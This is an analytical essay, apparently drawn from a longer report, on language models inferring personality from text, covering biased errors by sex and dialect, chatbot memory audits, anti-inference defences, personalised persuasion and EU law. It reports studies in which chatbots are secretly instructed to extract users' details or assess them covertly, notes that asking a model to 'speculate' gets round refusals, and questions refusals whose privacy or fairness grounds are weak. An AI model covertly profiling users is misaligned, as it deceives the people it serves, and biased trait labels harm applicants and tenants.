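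The mention of football is weaker evidence of extraversion than it looks. Harbison and Goel read GPT-4o mini's explanations for calling students extraverted, and found that references to sport and fitness appeared 14 times when the label was correct and 14 times when it was wrong. With the prompt that emphasised writing style, they appeared with 34 correct labels and 19 wrong ones, which is better but still a high error rate.

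Writing style can't fill the gap in so short a text. *The Language of Creativity* reports that introverts use more negations and tentative words. The statement has one of each, "haven't" and "probably", but the writer could have used neither in a different mood. In agreeableness, 62% of the Czech participants rated themselves high, so a model could often be right by guessing "high" without learning anything from the call to the sister.

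A defensible reply might therefore read:

> This writer may be a little more prone to worry than the average adult, since they say they worry about money more than they need to. My confidence in that is no more than 60%, and the move could explain the worry. The quiet evenings could suggest introversion, or just that they don't know many people there yet, so I wouldn't label their extraversion. I can't tell anything useful about the other three traits.

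This is more cautious than the opening section's hedged answer that extraversion was "probably low". If the user wrote the text, the chatbot can improve on this answer by asking what their evenings were like before they moved.

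## Unequal errors and stereotyped guesses

A model may refuse to infer someone's personality on the grounds that the guess would be unfair to a group the person belongs to. This objection can refer to three faults. The model may be less accurate for some groups, so that its scores match self-reports more closely for women than for men, for example. It may score one group higher or lower than another whose members describe themselves in the same way. Or it may rely on a stereotype about the group instead of anything the person wrote. A model that rated women slightly more agreeable than men simply because of their sex would have this third fault even if its average scores matched both groups' average self-reports.

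### Equal self-reports and unequal scores

Suppose that 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B describe themselves as equally conscientious on average, with the same spread. A model's inferred scores average 50 in group A and 47 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. An employer interviews everyone who scores above a cut-off. If the scores are normally distributed, the numbers invited are:

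| Cut-off | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 500 | 382 |
| 60 | 159 | 97 |
| 70 | 23 | 11 |

A gap of three points costs group B about a quarter of its interviews at the lowest cut-off and about half at the highest.

An ordinary accuracy test would miss this. If the scores correlate 0.30 with self-reports within each group, combining the groups lowers the correlation only to 0.297. To find the problem, a researcher has to compare the average error in each group.

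### Comparisons by sex, age, race and income

Peters and Matz made this comparison for their 1,000 Facebook users, about 630 of whom were women. Their test results imply that women rated themselves about 0.15 standard deviations higher than men on agreeableness, whereas GPT-4 rated the women about 0.89 higher. If an employer set a cut-off at the women's average, half of the women would pass on either measure. About 44% of the men would pass on self-reports, but only 19% on GPT-4's scores.

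The models did not exaggerate every familiar sex difference. Women also reported more neuroticism than men, by about 0.43 standard deviations, but the models' scores showed no significant gap. The questionnaire may explain part of the discrepancy in agreeableness, because IPIP's standard instructions ask people to compare themselves with others of their own sex, which would shrink any sex difference in self-reports. Women may also write more warmly on Facebook than equally agreeable men.

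There is less evidence that the models were worse at telling men apart. GPT-4's errors were larger for men on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, and larger for women on extraversion, but the correlations within each sex did not differ significantly. GPT-3.5 made larger errors on openness and conscientiousness for the older half of the users, while GPT-4 did not. The users' average age was 24, so these age results are a poor guide to how a model would treat applicants in their fifties.

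In their study of chatbot conversations, Peters and colleagues divided 566 participants by sex, age, race, education and income, and concluded that accuracy varied only marginally. That fairly describes the correlations, since two of the 25 comparisons were statistically significant and chance alone would produce about one. In both, GPT-4 was more accurate for people earning less than $50,000.

The average errors differed more often, in 7 of the 25 comparisons. Relative to self-reports, GPT-4 scored women about 0.24 points higher than men on neuroticism, on a five-point scale, and the older half about 0.31 points lower than the younger half on conscientiousness. None of the seven differences concerned race, and the large discrepancy between men and women on agreeableness did not recur.

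Neither sample is big enough to rule out substantial differences in accuracy. With 566 people in two equal groups, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true correlations are about as far apart as 0.14 and 0.36. To tell 0.25 from 0.35 with the same probability, they would need about 1,300 people in each group. Peters and colleagues, who call their findings preliminary, also put everyone who did not identify as White into a single group, which could hide opposite errors for, say, Black and Asian participants.

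### Guessing the group from the personality

Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, reversed the task. They gave five models 826 personality questionnaires, completed by GPT-4o rather than real people, and asked the models to describe a person who matched each one, including gender, race, religion, politics and sexual orientation. The questionnaire measures Hans Eysenck's traits instead of the Big Five. One of Eysenck's traits is "psychoticism", which psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour.

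When Amidei and colleagues changed the answers to maximise psychoticism, the share of LGBTQ+ people rose from 30% to 94% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 99% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They know of no research that links psychoticism to being LGBTQ+. With GPT-3.5 and two Llama models, the share never exceeded 3%.

Bayes' rule explains why this raises suspicions about inferences in the other direction:

P(high psychoticism | LGBTQ+) / P(high psychoticism) = P(LGBTQ+ | high psychoticism) / P(LGBTQ+).

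For Claude, the right-hand side is roughly 99% divided by 3%, or about 30. If all of its guesses came from one consistent set of probabilities, they would imply that LGBTQ+ people are about 30 times as likely as the average person to be very high in psychoticism.

But a model's guesses aren't necessarily consistent. A model asked to invent someone may produce the most typical example every time, which turns a slight association into a near-certainty. The smaller Llama model made every person it invented white, male and heterosexual. Eysenck's scale also covers disregard for convention, so GPT-4o and Claude may have associated LGBTQ+ identity with being unconventional rather than aggressive. To test for the stereotype directly, a researcher would have to give a model the same statement with and without a mention that the writer is gay, and compare the personality scores.

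### Changing the name or sex

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, ran a test of this kind with no statement. They told six models that they had decided to hire "Candidate A", gave the candidate's sex and had the models fill in a 100-item personality questionnaire about the candidate. One of the questionnaire's six traits, Emotionality, covers anxiety, fearfulness, dependence and sentimentality, so it overlaps with neuroticism.

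In English, Claude Opus 4.5 rated women 1.49 standard deviations higher than men on Emotionality, and GPT-5.2 rated them 1.76 higher, compared with a gap of 0.98 in Americans' self-reports. In Korean, Claude's gap was 2.04, five times the gap in Koreans' self-reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap in English was slightly below the American figure, and the Korean model HyperCLOVA X showed almost no gap.

The comparison with people probably overstates the stereotyping. In studies of people, the standard deviation measures how much individuals differ, but here it measures how much a model's answers about one imaginary candidate varied from run to run. If those answers varied less than people do, the same gap in points would equal more standard deviations. Still, the models were given only the candidate's sex, so any consistent difference must come from assumptions about men and women.

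A detailed description may leave less room for such assumptions. Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, wrote six profiles describing a person's warmth, behaviour in conflicts and similar qualities, then swapped the names and pronouns. Fourteen models gave the original and swapped versions average likeability scores of 4.22 and 4.21 out of 7, and 198 human raters showed no significant effect of gender either. With only six pairs of profiles, the study could have missed a modest effect.

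Names can affect a model's choices even when they don't suggest different groups. In *Fragile preferences*, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 résumé comparisons.

### Changing the dialect or fluency

Text can still show signs of its writer's background, such as dialect, after the name is removed. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) tested the effect of dialect by giving language models text in African American English and in standard American English. The models associated African American English with very negative stereotypes, even though their explicit statements about African Americans were more favourable.

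In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning. When the models rated each tweet separately, they scored the dialect versions as less articulate, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations of the paired differences. The difference was negligible for determination, perhaps the rated trait closest to conscientiousness. The gaps generally grew when the models saw both versions together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a chatbot to compare applicants may therefore get more biased ratings than one who submits each application separately.

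*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann et al., 2025) comes closest to testing the Big Five. The researchers paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects with standard German translations, then asked ten models which of the two writers each adjective in a list described. Some of the adjectives came from research on conscientiousness and openness. The models mostly assigned words like "sloppy" to the dialect writer and "organized" to the other, although an encyclopedia article gives almost no evidence of how organised its author is. Standard German with random errors produced a weaker effect, so the models were not just reacting to apparent typos.

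These results show how consistent the bias was but don't measure its size. The models had to choose one writer for every adjective, so even a tiny preference could produce a one-sided result. The difference might be much smaller if the models could abstain or rate the writers on a scale.

In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) compared emails by learners of Japanese with versions that native speakers had rewritten. All six models rated the learners lower on competence and warmth. GPT-5.4's gap in competence was 0.62 points on a five-point scale, slightly more than the 0.57 among Japanese raters. The models rarely mentioned competence when explaining their ratings, so a user would not have learned of the gap from GPT-5.4's explanations. The rewriting may have made some emails more polite as well as more fluent, which could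 account for part of the gap in warmth.

There seems to be no equally direct test of personality labels for second-language English. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that 34 models gave slightly worse replies when prompts with the same intent were written in less fluent English, but it measured the quality of the replies, not judgments of the writers.

### Personal statements and admissions essays

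Applicants also have different experiences to write about. *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, an analysis of 60,000 undergraduate applications, suggests that personal statements for jobs and graduate courses may reflect social class in similar ways. A reader who treats an expensive volunteering trip as a sign of openness could favour richer applicants without knowing anything about their families.

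The bias may also go in the opposite direction. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) had four small models judge 30,000 synthetic college applicants. The models tended to favour applicants from poorer backgrounds, even after the researchers controlled for academic performance. Each application was a list of facts, such as whether the applicant qualified for a fee waiver, so the result may not apply to essays.

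*Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (Lira, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) provides the most encouraging evidence. Research assistants and admissions officers marked 3,131 short essays for seven qualities, including leadership, perseverance and teamwork. The researchers trained models on these ratings and applied the models to another 306,463 essays. Average scores differed between demographic groups by about 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 for standardised test scores. The models' agreement with the research assistants was nearly the same for women (0.74) and men (0.73).

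However, Lira and colleagues used models trained specifically to detect whether an essay showed a quality such as leadership. A chatbot asked whether an applicant is conscientious has had neither that training nor the checks that followed. The researchers also tested their models against human judgments, and matching those judgments equally well for every group does not prove that the judgments were fair.

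### Whether human readers are fairer

Defenders of automated assessment can point out that people are biased too. Lira and colleagues recount that Columbia University began asking applicants for personal essays a century ago, and judged them for "good character", when its officials were worried about the growing number of Jewish students. Modern readers are inconsistent even without such motives, and when two admissions officers read the same essay, their ratings correlated only 0.28 on average. In the Japanese study, native speakers penalised learners more on warmth than any of the models did.

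A model is easier to audit than a committee. Researchers can give it thousands of pairs of texts that differ only in dialect, which would exhaust human readers and probably reveal the purpose of the test. If they find a gap in scores, they can try to correct it for every applicant at once. But when Kondapally and colleagues trained a model to score both dialects equally, some gaps shrank and others grew. A model would also repeat its mistakes across applicants, whereas human readers may make different mistakes from one another.

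To show that a model is fairer than the people who usually read applications, researchers would have to give both the same real applications and compare their ratings with the applicants' self-reports and, ideally, later performance. They would need enough applicants in each group to compare correlations, average errors and how many score above the employer's cut-off. The result would apply only to the model and prompt they tested. New versions would need their own audit, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed in how their errors varied with age.

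### Acting on a speculation

Calling the inferred scores speculative does not change who scores above a cut-off, so it helps only if the employer gives the scores less weight as a result. For example, the scores might count for a tenth of the total, with the rest coming from an unrelated test on which the groups do equally well. If 159 people from group A still pass, the same number as with the cut-off of 60, about 151 from group B will pass, instead of 97.

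Even a score with little official weight can decide close cases. If the employer uses it only to break ties between otherwise equal applicants, the applicant from group A will win about 58 times in 100.

Abstention protects people better, because an employer can't rank them by labels the model withheld. But it has to be even-handed. If a model abstained mostly on applications in second-language English, and the employer took a blank as a bad sign, those applicants would be at a disadvantage even without a label.

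## Privacy, what deployed chatbots record and what users expect

Refusing on privacy grounds can look odd when the user already has the text. The writer of the invented statement chose to mention the unpacked boxes and the worry about money, so it isn't clear what a refusal would keep private.

The writer did not share the conclusion drawn about their personality. "This person worries about money" only repeats what the writer said, but "this person is high in neuroticism" also suggests how they would cope with a harsh manager or a break-up, which they never mentioned. They probably won't know that anyone has drawn this conclusion, so they can't explain that they were worried because they had just paid for a move. Asking the model to speculate adds to the intrusion because it encourages conclusions that go even further beyond what the writer chose to disclose.

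Even someone who learns of a label may struggle to correct it. A person can correct a wrong city by naming the right one, but has no similar way to show that they aren't neurotic. Microsoft met this problem when it gave its Bing chatbot a memory. Mikhail Parakhin, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, recalls that the company first planned to let users see and edit their profiles. Users objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", so the company hid the profiles, which also left users unable to correct them.

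The technology news site Futurism describes a case in which the text was entirely public. A man who was dating the Financial Times journalist Jemima Kelly told her that he had asked ChatGPT for a psychological profile of her, and that it had written eight pages. Kelly didn't much mind at first, partly because he had told her, but she grew uneasy when she thought about who else could do the same. She then asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini whether it was ethical to profile someone without their consent. ChatGPT called it "invasive and unfair", and Gemini warned of a possible violation of privacy. When Kelly asked Gemini for a profile of herself, it wrote one without asking whether she had agreed and called it "speculative", a caveat about accuracy rather than privacy.

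### Private impressions and mass profiling

People have always drawn conclusions about one another from letters and gossip, and few would call that a violation of privacy. A friend may think the writer of the statement is anxious. The best reason to object when a chatbot does the same is that, until recently, close reading took so much time that hardly anyone was worth profiling.

Staab and colleagues estimate that a language model can infer personal details from people's writing 240 times as fast as a human reader and at a hundredth of the cost. In 2023 they spent about 112 hours, or 13 minutes per person, reading the comments of 520 Reddit users and recording each person's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status where they could. At the estimated speed, a model would take about three seconds per person. If job applications take as long to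 read, 10,000 of them would keep one person busy full-time for a year, while a model would need about nine hours. An employer who would never have paid someone to do this might well pay for a model to do it.

GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%). Some clues were slight. In an example based on the real comments, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that they live in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

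These attributes are not personality traits, so the 85.5% shouldn't be taken as a guide to the accuracy of Big Five labels. A mention of hook turns narrows a writer's location to a few cities, but no phrase is nearly as specific to conscientious people. Staab and colleagues also checked GPT-4 against their own reading of the comments, counted only the attributes they had felt fairly sure about, and picked forums where people tend to reveal such things. A personality study that kept only the traits human readers felt confident about might also report high accuracy, but it would be measuring agreement with those readers. When checked against self-reports, labels based on 200 Facebook updates are right about 60% of the time.

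Personality labels are wrong so often that they reveal less than a correct guess about someone's home city, but they are more likely to attach something false to the person. The privacy loss and the risk of a false label both arise when a landlord asks about a tenant, even if the chatbot calls its answer speculation. They don't arise when users ask about their own writing and nobody else sees the answer.

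### What ChatGPT has recorded about its users

Chatbots sometimes decline to describe a person's character on request, but ChatGPT also stores information about its own users. Since 2024, it has had a memory feature that carries information from one conversation to the next.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the memories ChatGPT saves about its users. They recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their data from OpenAI and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories for 65 of these users. Only 84 of these memories (4%) followed a message with a word such as "remember" or "store". ChatGPT had written the other 96% without a detectable request.

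Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the entries and checked a sample by hand. They found psychological information in 52% of entries, and 97% of the people who had any memories had at least one such entry. The table gives the four most common kinds. The shares overlap because one entry can be of several kinds.

| Kind | Share of psychological entries | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desires | 73% | "a strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life" |
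| Intentions | 16% | "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation" |
| Emotions | 14% | "User has been feeling lonely at times" |
| Beliefs | 11% | "User relies heavily on advice and recommendations from ChatGPT" |

The 52% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because "desires" includes preferences, so a taste for short answers could count as psychological information. The entries also aren't Big Five labels. Dash and colleagues place most of them between passing moods and lasting traits, because they concern a person's goals and plans. A few are closer to traits, such as the entry that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions".

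GPT-4o compared the entries with each user's full history and classified 77% as stating or paraphrasing something the user had written, 14% as following logically from it, and 9% as having weak support or none. Some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else.

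Garimella's larger analysis, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found the same pattern. It used GPT-5 to label 12,112 memories from 766 users, and found signs that users had explicitly requested only 0.6% of them. About 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit, but one recorded a user's belief that they might have antisocial personality disorder. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass that may contain errors. Sorting people's private details has also become cheap. This analysis took a few hours and cost less than $10, or under a tenth of a cent per memory.

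More than a quarter of these users had memories that identified someone else, such as a child, a colleague or a former partner. If a user pastes in a friend's messages and mentions that the friend is getting divorced, ChatGPT could decline to label the friend's personality but still save a note about the divorce that the friend would have no way of discovering.

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes how ChatGPT began to draw "insights" from all of a user's past chats as well as from the list of saved memories. One profile made up of such insights, which appears in Schneier's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (2025), gave the user's average message length and rated 30 of the last 121 messages as "good interaction quality" and 9 as bad. In June 2026, OpenAI began to introduce a system that goes through past conversations in the background and keeps a summary of the user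 up to date, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026). OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that users can read this summary, correct it and tell ChatGPT which subjects to avoid.

The percentages from the two audits therefore describe the older list of saved memories. Nobody seems to have published a similar audit of the new system. One would be harder to carry out because, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". If a user selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT refers to the information less, but the original chat remains.

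Keeping such notes is not strictly inconsistent with having the model decline to label people. The notes mostly concern the person who typed the information, and that person can delete them or turn the memory off. A stranger whose messages someone pastes into a chatbot can do neither. But if ChatGPT may record a user's fear of failure without being asked, privacy is a poor reason for refusing to tell the same user what their diary suggests about neuroticism. That user has at least asked for the inference, and gets to see it.

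Ordinary chats probably contain little evidence of personality. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) assume that nobody can reliably reconstruct a user's personality from a short chat about tasks. This assumption fits the correlation of only 0.117 that Peters and colleagues found for people who had talked to an ordinary assistant. Several years of chats might reveal much more, but researchers have not yet compared a long ChatGPT history with its owner's personality questionnaire.

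### What people think a model can infer

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people know what they are giving away when they write online or to a chatbot. The 240 participants, all adults in the United States, each read four short comments from a synthetic dataset. For each comment, they rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of the eight attributes that Staab and colleagues had used. Only one attribute was inferable from each comment.

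Participants rated the inferable attribute "likely" or "very likely" 48% of the time. Random answers would have scored 40%, because two of the five options counted as correct. Participants did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). In one comment, someone who had turned 30 wrote that people now "respected me driving them around more", from which a model could infer that the writer drove a taxi. 8% of participants got all four comments right, and 14% got none.

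Participants also thought that models could infer attributes that the models couldn't. They averaged 0.58 on a second score, which gave equal weight to spotting the inferable attribute and to ruling out the other seven. Wang and colleagues compare this with 0.40 for random answers, but answering "very unlikely" to every question would have scored 0.50. By that comparison, the participants knew very little about what a model could infer.

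After learning which attribute a model could infer, 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four comments, while 28% were not concerned about any. They hadn't written the comments, so they may have cared less than they would about their own messages. They also knew by then that the study was about privacy, which may have made them care more.

None of the eight attributes was a personality trait, so people's beliefs about personality inference could be quite different. They may well overestimate how accurately models can infer personality. A user who has seen a model name someone's home city from a remark about traffic may assume that it can judge character equally well. That user would have more reason to both fear and believe the model's labels.

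What people reveal to a chatbot also depends on what it asks. Staab and colleagues simulated chatbots that had secret instructions to find out their users' age, sex and place of residence. The simulated users had instructions not to reveal these details, but the chatbots still guessed them correctly 59% of the time. Peters and colleagues similarly told a chatbot to assess personality covertly. Someone who agrees to a friendly chat with either chatbot has not knowingly agreed to be assessed.

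### Editing text before anyone can analyse it

If companies' refusals don't reliably protect writers, removing names and places from their own text won't be enough either. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymising tool, which removed the locations it detected but left local slang and habits. GPT-4 still inferred location correctly about 55% of the time, down from about 86%.

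People find it difficult to remove such clues by hand. Wang and colleagues asked participants to rewrite each comment so that a model could no longer infer the attribute, and 28% of the rewrites succeeded. Given a simple instruction, ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time. Many participants changed the wording but left the clue in place. One, for example, changed "driving them around" to "when I gave them rides". A better rewrite changed "MBA" to "my degree", which hid the type of degree but kept the point of the comment.

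Dash and colleagues instead rewrote questions to chatbots so that they no longer mentioned the user. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They report that over 94% of the rewrites prevented the model from attributing sensitive information to the user. This works when the user wants general information, but someone who wants advice about their own life has to describe it.

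*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* reports the strongest published results. Its method rewrites the most revealing parts of a text and adds wording that makes a model decline to infer anything about the writer. On open models, the accuracy of inferences about attributes such as age and location fell from about 50% to below 5%. Only the rewriting is available for closed models such as GPT-4o, which power the chatbots most people use, because finding the added wording requires access to a model's internal probabilities.

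The method also shows that a refusal need not reflect any judgment about privacy, since wording added to the text can trigger it, just as a request to "speculate" can make a model answer. For models that answer anyway, the researchers offer a version that steers them to a wrong answer. This may protect someone from a stalker if the wrong answer is a home city, but an applicant wrongly rated low in conscientiousness could lose an interview.

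Nobody appears to have tested this method on personality. It would probably work less well there, because the evidence for a trait is spread across a whole text rather than contained in one phrase like "hook turn". The chatbot rewrites that Sourati and colleagues tested kept most of the personality signal, although the rewrites weren't meant to hide anything.

### Whether inferred traits make persuasion more effective

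Many people worry more about what a company might do with a personality label than about the label itself. An advertiser or a political campaign could infer each person's traits and tailor messages to them. According to Toner's *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, some AI systems already build detailed user profiles with predicted preferences and patterns of behaviour. Garimella points out that ChatGPT's memories contain much of what an advertiser would want to know, but found no evidence that anyone was using them for advertising.

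Models can adjust their arguments to a personality. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Płudowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models*, asked 19 models to change the mind of someone with a low, medium or high level of one Big Five trait, on subjects such as abortion and the death penalty. The models used more words about achievement for conscientious people and more words about anxiety for neurotic ones. They produced no argument in about a fifth of 11,400 attempts. Anthropic's and Meta's models declined most often, perhaps because of the subjects rather than the profiling. The researchers counted words and did not test whether the arguments persuaded anyone.

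Experiments with real audiences give mixed results. The best-known positive finding comes from four studies that Matz and colleagues ran with 1,788 people in 2024. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's personalised messages had significantly more influence in these studies than messages without personalisation. This comparison can't show that models out-persuade humans, although the paper treats it as proof that they can. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of any overall difference between models and people.

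However, some large studies found hardly any benefit from tailored messages over good generic ones, according to a review in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026). The paper also cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but didn't consistently change how much they donated. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

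Only some of this research concerns personality rather than politics or demographics. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested personality targeting directly. They had GPT-3.5 write one-line phone advertisements for people high in openness or neuroticism. Each of 400 participants rated one advertisement, written by either GPT-3.5 or a person, and later filled in a questionnaire. Open people rated GPT-3.5's openness advertisement 4.14 out of 5, while everyone else who saw it rated it 3.71. Neurotic people rated the neuroticism advertisement slightly lower than others did, though the difference could be due to chance.

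Meguellati and colleagues' comparison can't establish their conclusion that matching works for openness. Open people liked the advertisement more than other people did, but they may just be keener on new phones. To isolate the effect of tailoring, the researchers would have to compare how the same kind of people respond to different advertisements. When participants later saw all four advertisements side by side, 58% chose one of the two written for open people, so an advertiser who showed everyone an openness advertisement might do quite well without knowing anyone's personality.

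Tailoring messages would also work less well in practice than in these experiments. The researchers used people's questionnaire answers, and an advertiser who has only their posts would often get the trait wrong. Suppose that a well-matched message persuades one more person in 100 than a generic message does, and a mismatched one persuades one fewer. In an audience of a million, tailoring would persuade 10,000 extra people if every trait label were correct, but only 2,000 if 60% were correct (6,000 gained minus 4,000 lost).

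Those 2,000 votes are a fifth of the possible benefit, but they can decide a close election, and the messages cost almost nothing to write. A campaign can benefit even if the labels are wrong for 400,000 of the people it targets, because they only need to be right slightly more often than chance. But if an employer or a date gives someone a wrong label, the labels' average accuracy doesn't help that person.

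## What the law says about inferred personality

Someone whose personality an employer has wrongly labelled has some legal protection. In the European Union and California, a guess about a person's character can count as personal information, and the law restricts what organisations may do with it, though it leaves private individuals much freer.

### When a guess is personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016) defines profiling as any automated processing of personal data to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of someone. Its examples include performance at work, reliability, interests and behaviour. The list doesn't mention personality, but it is only illustrative, and reliability is close to conscientiousness. A manager who pastes a colleague's emails into a chatbot and asks whether she is disorganised is profiling her,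 whereas reaching that conclusion by reading the emails doesn't count because it isn't automated. The definition covers attempts to "analyse or predict", so an uncertain answer counts too.

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments. A model's description of a named applicant as low in conscientiousness is also an assessment, and it relates to the applicant even if it is wrong.

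Text without a name is harder to classify. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court held that coded data can be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people concerned without being personal data for a recipient that can't. The invented statement about unpacked boxes would therefore be personal data for an employer who knew who had sent it, but perhaps not for the company running the chatbot. The European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR, but the member states' latest compromise text, from May, dropped it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that proposed changes to the rules on automated decisions also seemed to have been dropped.

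### When a guess gets special protection

Article 9 of the GDPR bars organisations from processing sensitive data, such as data about a person's health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, unless an exception like explicit consent applies. Personality isn't on the list, but Article 9 can cover ordinary data if it allows someone to infer sensitive information, as three rulings show.

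In 2022, in a case about a Lithuanian law that required officials to declare their interests online, the Court of Justice held that Article 9 applied because publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta's tracking of people across websites, the court added that Article 9 applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company was not looking for it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even though the medicines are only probably for the customer.

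The last two rulings make it hard to argue that a guess is exempt because it is a guess. A model's reply that a writer "may have an anxiety disorder" is very likely health data, even with the hedge. It is less clear whether "high neuroticism" is health data, because the trait isn't a diagnosis but is associated with anxiety and depression. If any statistical association were enough, nearly every fact about a person would need special protection, since openness is associated with political views and age with health. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on a Big Five score.

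### Rights to object, correct and claim compensation

When an organisation profiles people on the basis of its own "legitimate interests", Article 21 lets them object. The organisation must then stop, unless it has compelling reasons that override theirs. If they object to profiling for direct marketing, it must always stop.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract and decisions authorised by law. The EU's Court of Justice read this right broadly in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gave lenders the probability that a customer would repay. The court held that calculating this probability was profiling, and that it was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on the result.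 A recruitment firm that sells personality scores could be in the same position, even if its clients make the final choice.

People can also ask to see their data and have errors corrected. Labelling the result as speculation has some legal value here, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. A record that "the model guessed that she is disorganised" may be accurate even if she isn't disorganised. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the UK's version of the GDPR, advises organisations to mark such outputs in their records as statistical guesses.

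People can get compensation for a breach of the GDPR only if they prove it harmed them, but the harm doesn't have to reach any threshold of seriousness. The Court of Justice ruled this in 2023 in a case about Austria's postal service, which had used social and demographic data to estimate people's political leanings. A man sued because it had linked him to a party whose views he found offensive.

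### The AI Act's two bans on using personality

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some uses of AI, including social scoring, which it defines partly by reference to "known, inferred or predicted" personality characteristics. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that a score can be a number, a ranking or a label. They describe predicted characteristics as estimates with less than 100% accuracy. A speculative Big Five label fits the descriptions of both a score and a predicted characteristic.

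The ban has further conditions that most personality inferences won't meet. The evaluation must cover a period of time, which generally rules out a single rating from one text. The score must also lead to worse treatment that either occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from or is unjustified or disproportionate. A landlord who used a model to rate tenants from years of their social media posts, then rejected those rated "disagreeable", would be at serious risk of violating the ban. A university that rates applicants on their admission essays is using data from the same context, so the ban could apply only if the resulting treatment were unjustified or disproportionate.

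The second ban covers AI that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The reason is that people should be judged on what they have done. "Personality traits" is much broader here than in psychology, and the Act's examples include nationality, debts and type of car. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban wouldn't apply if officers suspected someone because of fingerprints, but it would if they had only a model's rating of the person's messages as impulsive and hostile.

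Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The bans cover companies that sell AI systems and organisations that use them. The European Commission expects users not to bypass a system's safety guardrails for a prohibited purpose, so an organisation that got round a refusal by asking a model to "speculate" would make its position worse.

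### High-risk rules for hiring and education

The Act permits AI in hiring and education but classes many uses as high-risk, including filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, deciding university admissions and allocating work based on personal traits. Providers of such systems will have to manage risks, allow for human oversight and state how accurate the systems are. A seller of a personality tool would have to find a measure of accuracy to declare, and the correlations in most published tests are too low to help sell the tool.

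The Act exempts systems that do only minor or preparatory work, unless they profile people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that having a human involved doesn't change the classification. In this respect the Act is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement.

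Whether a general-purpose chatbot is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, including how the provider presents it, and not just on whether someone could use it to rank applicants. According to a passage from the draft guidelines quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them elsewhere. If the provider has genuinely excluded hiring and an employer uses the chatbot for it anyway, the employer may have changed the system's purpose and so taken on the provider's duties.

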